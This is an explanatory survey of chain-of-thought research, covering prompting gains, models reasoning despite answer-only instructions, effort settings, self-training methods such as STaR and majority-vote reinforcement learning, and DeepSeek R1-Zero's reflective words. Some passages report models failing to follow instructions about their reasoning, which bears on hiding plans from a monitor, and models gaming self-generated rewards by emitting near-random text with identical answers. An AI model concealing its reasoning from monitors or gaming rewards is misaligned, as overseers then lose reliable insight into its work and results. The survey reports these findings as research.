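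ChatGPT tended to answer questions about tracking objects through a series of swaps immediately, even though they plainly call for written steps. Chen and colleagues suspected that its training had included arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions, so that arithmetic questions prompted it to write steps. They had no access to the training data, but noted that OpenAI had mixed the training sets of GSM8K and MATH into the data for GPT-4. Their explanation fits the uneven pattern better than a general ability to tell when steps are needed.

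By 2024, developers were deliberately training this default into their chat models. But written steps helped much more on some tasks than others. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

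They found the same divide in their tests of 14 models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and models did better still when they wrote a formal plan for a separate solver to execute.

Sprague and colleagues used direct-answer prompts designed to prevent step-by-step reasoning, so they measured the value of the steps themselves. Asking for steps has less value when a model would have written them anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" both with an order to answer directly and with no such order, asking 198 PhD-level science questions 25 times each. Compared with the order to answer directly, it raised average performance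 by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without that order, most of the models reasoned briefly by default.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little in models with built-in reasoning. It raised scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made replies take 20% to 80% longer. It could also make older models less consistent. The number of questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%.

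### Reasoning against instructions

Telling a model to answer directly does not always stop it from reasoning first, which affects any measurement that relies on such an instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. On average, 43% of the replies to GSM8K and MATH-500 questions ran past 16 tokens. Some of these long replies just restated the question, but a second model that read a sample found a real reasoning step in 63% of the long GSM8K replies and 68% of the long MATH-500 ones. This implies that the models reasoned in somewhat more than a quarter of all their replies. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were still long.

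To get a truly direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. The two baselines gave very different results for Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting improved on the forced answers by 16.0 points but on the requested ones by only 2.7. Long replies explain most of the difference. If long replies score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

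gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of requested replies that are long. For Qwen4-Max w was 0.79, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. Someone who saw only the 2.7 points might conclude that the model hardly benefits from written steps, when it was already writing them in most of its supposedly direct answers. The forced baseline has a drawback of its own, because starting a reply and cutting it short can disturb the model in other ways.

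Few-shot examples, originally used to make models write out steps, suppressed unrequested steps better than an instruction did. When Ariel and colleagues put five example questions with answers but no steps into the prompt, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that turning off a model's official thinking mode does not always stop it from reasoning either. With the mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote an explicit inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across the six models they tested, this reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones. Adding candidate answers to an open-ended question also made it easier to get an answer without reasoning. On open-ended tasks, a strict answer-only instruction raised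 the share of replies without reasoning from almost none to about 40% in five of the models, but it lowered average accuracy by about 15 points.

How well a model can turn off its reasoning depends on how it was trained. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models with a reasoning mode and a direct mode separate the two better if they first learn to reason and then learn the modes from different questions, with more data and a moderately larger share of direct answers. On MATH-500, this recipe cut the average length of direct-mode replies from 1,085 to 585 and the uses of "wait" and similar words in them from 5,917 to 522, without reducing accuracy. The separation was incomplete, since these words still appeared in direct replies.

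### How models come to vary the length

Current products mostly let users choose a level of reasoning effort rather than turn reasoning off. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. Anthropic no longer lets users disable thinking in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, though they still can in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest effort settings. Anthropic's documentation describes thinking as "adaptive", meaning the model determines whether and how long to think about a request. In Fable 5.2, the effort setting controls how deeply the model thinks.

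An effort setting can reach the model as ordinary text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose prompt format is public, receive it as a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high". The model must have learned what the line means during training.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to adjust its length because the reward need not depend on the reasoning text. In DeepSeek-R1's training, as Raschka explains, only the final answer and its format counted, so the chain could grow wherever extra steps led to more correct answers. A developer can discourage needless length by subtracting a small charge for each token. Suppose that on an easy problem an attempt of 200 tokens succeeds 95% of the time and one of 2,000 tokens 96%, while on a hard problem the figures are 10% and 60%. A correct answer earns 1, and the average reward is then:

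| Problem | Charge per token | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0001 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Hard | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Easy | 0.0005 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| Hard | 0.0005 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

With the lower length penalty, training favours short answers to easy problems and long answers to hard ones, while the higher penalty favours short answers to both. If the developer applies the lower penalty when the input contains "high" and the higher penalty when it contains "low", the model can learn both settings. Other schemes are possible, and companies may combine this one with example answers of different lengths.

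A model trained like this would have learned from its own attempts when longer reasoning is worthwhile, a judgement that a person had to make for PaLM. The developer would still have set the penalty for each token, and the user or the product would have set the level of effort. So prompting may explain why the model reasons at a given setting, but not why it reasons longer on one question than on another.

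Models tend to give long replies more often to harder questions, even when the prompt doesn't ask for working. Ariel and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how often other models got it wrong when forced to answer directly. Each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply by 1.11. At that rate, a model that replied at length to 40% of the questions that 20% of the others got wrong would do so for about 55% of the questions that 80% got wrong. The effect is modest, and many of the long replies went to easy questions.

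### Control over the wording

Models have much less control over the form of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the chain that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

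Models follow such instructions better in their final outputs than in their chains of thought, so misunderstanding cannot fully explain the failures. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the accompanying paper, gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this in only 5% of its chains of thought.

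Larger models were somewhat better at following instructions about their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In an Olmo 3 model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A plausible reason is that the reward depended on the answer, so the model never had to practise following such instructions. OpenAI later found, in work on what affects monitorability, that reinforcement learning could also increase models' control over their reasoning, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

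OpenAI welcomes the poor control because a model that cannot easily reword its reasoning on request may also struggle to hide it from a monitor. The tests are only a proxy for that, since avoiding a word when instructed to differs from concealing a plan.

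## Training a model on its own reasoning

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can make a model reason without being prompted to, but somebody has to write the solutions. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google tried using solutions the model had written itself. Many of these were wrong, so the researchers needed a way to pick out the good ones. Later methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

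Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a pretrained model, thousands of problems with answers but no working, and about ten worked examples. Each round of their method goes as follows:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model attempt every problem once.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write its reasoning again. Keep the new solution if it ends in the correct answer.
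4. Delete the hints and fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the solutions kept.
5. Start the next round with the fine-tuned model.

Nobody checks the reasoning. The method assumes that reasoning which reaches the right answer is usually better than reasoning which does not.

With 1,000 problems, the rounds might go like this (the numbers are invented):

| Round | Solved without a hint | Solved only with a hint | No usable solution |
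|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 450 | 150 | 400 |
| 3 | 500 | 120 | 380 |
| 4 | 505 | 117 | 378 |

After the first round, the model trains on 500 solutions. The other 500 problems contribute nothing because the method leaves out failed attempts and does not train the model to avoid its wrong answers. In round 2, 100 of these problems yield a solution because something the model learned from the other problems helps with them. By round 4, almost no new problems yield solutions, and 378 have never appeared in the training data. Without hints, the model would have had only 300 solutions to learn from in the first round.

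In the experiments, the final training data covered 86.7% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but only 28.7% of those in GSM8K, leaving out more than 5,000 of its 7,473 problems. Hints accounted for 8.5 percentage points of the coverage on CommonsenseQA and 0.5 points on GSM8K. They probably helped less on GSM8K because it is easier to explain why grapes go in a grocery cart before checkout than to work out which operations produced the number 64.

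Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and compared STaR with fine-tuning GPT-J to give the answer directly:

| Method | Addition, 1 to 5 digits (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | under 1 for two digits | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 76.3 | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | not stated | 68.8 | 10.1 |
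| STaR with hints | 89.5 | 72.5 | 10.7 |

STaR did better than direct fine-tuning on all three tasks. On CommonsenseQA, it almost matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers. But not all of its gain over the base model came from better reasoning. Without written steps, GPT-J scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA before fine-tuning and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, so it could learn a lot about this test without practising reasoning.

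Addition looks most like a new capability, but people supplied the procedure and GPT-J learned to carry it out reliably. The worked examples in the prompt spelled out the whole method, column by column with the carried digits, for every length from one to five digits. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers even with these examples, but it reached 32% accuracy after one round of training with hints. After further training on longer sums, it solved many with nine or ten digits, which it had never seen in training.

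Checking only the final answer lets bad reasoning into the training data. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Some of the model's solutions restated the question, claiming that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. Still, when crowd workers compared explanations for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

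The starting model must also be able to produce some correct solutions. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not begin the process even on arithmetic.

### Removing human solutions, answers and problems

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's own solutions could replace human ones as training data. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass an automatic check, fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats. On competition mathematics and programming, Google's PaLM 2 models improved considerably more with this method than with human-written solutions. One reason may be that a model can supply many different correct solutions to the same problem.

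ReST-EM uses no hints, because in early tests hints produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with sampling at higher temperatures, which ReST-EM relies on. The difference may come from the starting models, since a weak model sampled at a higher temperature is more likely to reach a right answer by luck.

ReST-EM still needs an answer key or program tests. *Self-consistency* offered a way to train without them. It answers a question by sampling several chains of thought and choosing the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) suggested that the chains reaching that answer could serve as training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this with the largest version of PaLM in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions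 per question and trained the model on every solution that reached the majority answer.

One question asks for the cost of a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Of three sampled solutions, two give $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. The vote rejects the third without requiring the correct answer to be known. The more solutions agreed on an answer, the more likely it was to be right.

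Training raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting used at test time in both cases. Before this training, voting alone had raised the score from about 57% to 74.4%. After training, the model's single answers scored close to the old model's voted answers across the six tasks tested, and sometimes higher. Much of the training therefore seems to have taught the model to do in one attempt what had previously taken 32. The method still relied on human-written questions and a few worked examples. Huang and colleagues also had PaLM write the examples itself, starting from "Let's think step by step", and it scored 74.2% on GSM8K with them.

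Zelikman's follow-up, *Quiet-STaR* (2024), trained a model on ordinary web text instead of problem sets. As *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explains, the model writes a short "thought" after each token, between two learned markers, to help it predict the tokens that follow. Training then reinforces the thoughts that help. For example, if a text reads "three boxes of four pens, making" and the next word is "twelve", training would reinforce a thought that raises the probability of "twelve" from 0.2 to 0.6. Nobody writes questions or answers for this training, but the people who wrote the web text have in effect supplied both. The training improved the model's performance on separate reasoning tests.

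Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, uses majority votes as rewards. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the reward for a solution y as

r(y) = 1 if y reaches the most common answer among the current samples, and 0 otherwise.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) takes a new majority vote among the model's answers after every update, whereas PaLM's training solutions came from votes by the original model. It is called "test-time" because the model can be trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, as measured by the majority answer among 64 samples. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's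 majority vote. However, Qwen models are unusual because they can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

The methods still depend on different outside inputs:

| Method | Worked examples | Problems | Answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | About ten per task | Yes | Yes | Match with the answer key |
| ReST-EM | A few in the prompt | Yes | Answers or program tests | Match with the key, or a test run |
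| Fine-tuning on majority votes | A few, or self-written | Yes | No | One vote by the starting model |
| Quiet-STaR | None | Ordinary text | The text that follows | Better prediction of that text |
| TTRL | None | Yes | No | A new vote at every update |

All of them also start from a pretrained model, which may have seen many worked solutions.

### Where the improvement comes from

An answer key adds information from outside the model. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, learning which attempt was right provides three bits. Taking a vote among the model's own answers adds no outside information. The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that a model cannot create information by training on its own output, so it is puzzling that such training helps.

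Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. Suppose a model can open its reply in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.30. The second opening has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening and misses the more probable reply. Finding the most probable reply can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given reply is easy. A developer can therefore sample 50 replies, keep the most probable and train the model to write it directly.

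They call this process *sharpening*. It requires a self-reward, r_self, which is a score for each reply that comes from the model alone, such as the reply's probability or the model's own verdict on it. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards replies with a higher self-reward, so that ideally its reply to a prompt x is

π̂(x) ≈ the reply y with the highest r_self(y | x; π_base),

where π_base is the original model. Other researchers use the word more loosely for any training that makes a model's existing correct answers more frequent.

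Sharpening improves accuracy only if replies with a high self-reward tend to be correct. In Huang and colleagues' tests, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. But in Wang and Zhou's test of PaLM 2 on GSM8K, choosing the most probable of ten continuations solved fewer problems than greedy decoding did. The original model must also give good replies enough probability for sampling to find them, a condition known as coverage. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual replies can relax this condition.

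Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain by judging its own work. Their generation-verification gap, for a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them, is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J is the average score, û_g is the checker's rating of each answer, and w turns the rating into a weight. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

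Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples, and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It accepts 32% + 18% = 50% of its answers, and 32/50 = 64% of these are correct. The gap is 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In this example it is 24/60, or 0.4. A model that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero, however many samples it drew.

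The accuracy gained by having a model filter its own answers varied widely between tasks. Qwen-2's 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added less than 0.3 percentage points, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't identify the correct answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is easier than solving, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. The smallest models tested also could not usefully check their own answers to school mathematics problems.

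Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues retrained Qwen-1.5 models on their own approved GSM8K solutions, the gap was almost zero after two or three rounds for both the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models had become more reliable but had lost some of their rarer correct answers. Part of the first round's gain came from learning to write answers in the required format, which has little to do with reasoning.

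A model can keep improving for longer when its answers are easy to check. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own expressions. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the models kept improving at the puzzle. He et al. class this as an external reward. That seems generous, since the same model does the checking, but they are right that arithmetic gives it something definite to check.

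### When the majority is wrong

Votes can also make a model more confident in a mistake. He and colleagues analysed TTRL with the same formula for reinforcement learning that describes elicitation. If each update reaches its ideal result, it multiplies the weight of the majority answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 3, a popular wrong answer would take over like this:

| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer |
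|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

Real updates move the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. But He and colleagues proved that this answer's share still approaches 100% if it stays the majority and every update increases its share. This holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

Taking more samples does not correct a majority vote when the model itself favors a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from bad luck in a small sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 40% of the time. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement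 Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder problems, which are the ones a model most needs to learn from.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with majority votes and, for comparison, with the real answers. They then tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the vote-trained model roughly doubled the original model's score. It matched training on real answers with two of the three training sets. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on real answers continued to improve the model.

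As accuracy fell, agreement among the samples rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal strategy under the reward, since identical answers always agree.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports that prolonged training with such rewards failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model still collapsed when the reward was its own certainty.

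Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Real answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the votes.** Training stayed stable when the original model chose all the majority answers in advance, as PaLM had done.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO worked about as well as training on the whole set with real answers. The model could identify these problems without an answer key, by how strongly its samples agreed.

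He and colleagues found that training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did. They think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards, such as discarding votes without a clear winner, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

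In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, trained a model on those wrong answers, and found that it improved on other problems. This is hard to explain if a vote can only reinforce the answer the model already tends to give to a problem.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation. Each update combines many problems and changes weights they all share, so a problem's own label causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes largely cancel out if they push the weights in unrelated directions, while right votes add up. In tests on five models, the average update from votes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the average update from real answers. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards did not change the direction. But when the researchers reversed a similar share based on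 solution length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction, because the errors all pushed the same way.

This also explains how a model can correct an answer that most of its samples get wrong. Before training with votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 updates on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance changes between samples would produce. What the model knew about some problems had helped it with others, without any information from outside.

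The explanation fits the early gains better than the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues used short training runs and did not analyse what happened after step 15, when the vote-trained model's output became much more random. Giving every question the same answer is also a shared error, which would not cancel out. Even within 20 updates, training on real answers raised the model's majority-vote score on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%.

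## Reinforcement learning from a base model and the origin of self-correction

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that wrote a long chain of thought before each answer and did much better than earlier models in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report describing a model that came close to o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any example solutions. It called the resulting model R1-Zero, and researchers now call this kind of training zero RL. That September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account with a long supplement in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

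R1-Zero sometimes stopped mid-solution to reconsider a step, and DeepSeek wrote that this behavior arose spontaneously. If so, it is one of the best candidates for a bootstrapped capability, because R1-Zero's training supplied problems and an automatic check but no worked solutions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The template around each problem prompted the model to think before answering. It did not prompt the model to correct itself, since it did not mention checking, reflecting or any method of solving problems. DeepSeek left out such advice to see what would develop without it.

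Each attempt could earn a reward for accuracy and another for format. To check accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the answers because a model can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes over a long training run.

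*DeepSeek-R1* reports these results, alongside those of the September 2024 version of o1:

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer (%) | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers (%) | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500, one answer (%) | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,843 | 1,444 |

R1-Zero started at 15.6% on the AIME with one answer per problem. The Nature supplement gives a higher final score of 77.9%. It also shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rising from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easiest levels soon reached its ceiling. Over the same period, the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length.

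R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked examples, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero. R1-Zero is better evidence about what reinforcement learning can do without such examples, although R1 was more useful as a product.

### GRPO and a group of eight answers

DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model writes G answers, o₁ to o_G, and the rules give them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

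Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. STaR, by contrast, left its failed attempts out of the training data.

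To limit how far a single round of training can move the model, GRPO maximizes

J = (1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL,

averaged over questions. Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer oᵢ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing more from a correct answer once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Because R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps, DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference copy with the latest model.

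The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are correct:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are wrong and earn the same format reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If only some of the wrong answers earn the format reward, the model can still learn to use the markers, but it can't learn any mathematics from the group.

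If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that there is no signal if the model never samples a correct answer. Practice on other problems may still enable the model to solve the problem later.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek illustrated R1-Zero's reflection with a solution from partway through training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

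*DeepSeek-R1* calls this an aha moment for the researchers as well, and presents it as a sign that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced strategies on its own. The example is less impressive than its fame suggests. After the restart, the model again began by squaring both sides, and the printed excerpt stops before an answer, so readers cannot tell whether the second attempt went better.

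DeepSeek's counts of reflective words over the whole run are stronger evidence. Three experts chose ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "verify". According to the Nature supplement, these words appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

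But these are total counts, and the answers were getting longer. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to both models, R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, eight times the base model's 621. The total count of the ten words could therefore rise five- to sevenfold without the words becoming more common per page. The late surge in "wait" was too sudden to be explained by length.

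DeepSeek's later account also disclosed more about the base model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers by describing the model in less human terms and adding details about the training data. In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces. It also says that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it had not deliberately included synthetic data. These admissions are hard to reconcile with the supplement's description of R1-Zero's exploration as "independent of human priors".

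The claim that R1-Zero taught itself to reflect covers its use of the word "wait", its correction of mistakes and its gain in accuracy, which need not have the same origin. A model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step, or correct a mistake without writing "wait". It can also become more accurate by making fewer mistakes in the first place.

### Where "wait" came from

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's template and found that, even before reinforcement learning, it wrote "Aha!" and "wait" in some of its solutions. In one, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero from this same model, whereas earlier sceptics had tested only the base models behind imitations of R1-Zero.

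*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced "wait" through the training histories of many open models to find out where such words usually come from. The researchers had each version of a model solve MATH-500 problems and counted how often it wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens, treating rates below 0.05 as near absence.

They examined 18 zero-RL runs from nine base models that lacked the word, in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still almost never wrote "wait". The table shows some of these runs together with other kinds of training:

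| Model | Training | MATH-500 (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero RL | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
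| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Zero RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens and did not substitute phrases such as "hmm" or "hold on". In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" accounted for almost all the sentence openings that matched their list of possible revision markers. They treat "however" as an ordinary connective, which is probably right in most cases, but it can also introduce a correction.

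Fine-tuning on other models' reasoning had a very different effect. Of 14 models that did not use "wait" beforehand, 13 used it afterward. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to begin sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Olmo 3's published versions provide the clearest history. "Wait" was nearly absent throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the developers added written-out reasoning to the data. About 89% of these occurrences opened a sentence, where a writer would usually reconsider something. The timing alone does not establish which documents the model learned the word from, but the experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a similar mid-training mix showed that a model can learn an opening word from such data.

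Olmo 3 already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning, which then made the word more frequent. During zero RL, its rate rose from about 5 to a peak of 17 per 1,000 tokens and ended near 12.7. The model's usage also became sloppier. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and one solution contained the word 36 times.

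This growth depended on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from a reference model, "wait" did not become more frequent. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. The word went from 7.52 uses per 1,000 tokens to none in more than three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A follow-up run with a higher length limit gave almost the same result, so the limit alone did not cause the word to disappear.

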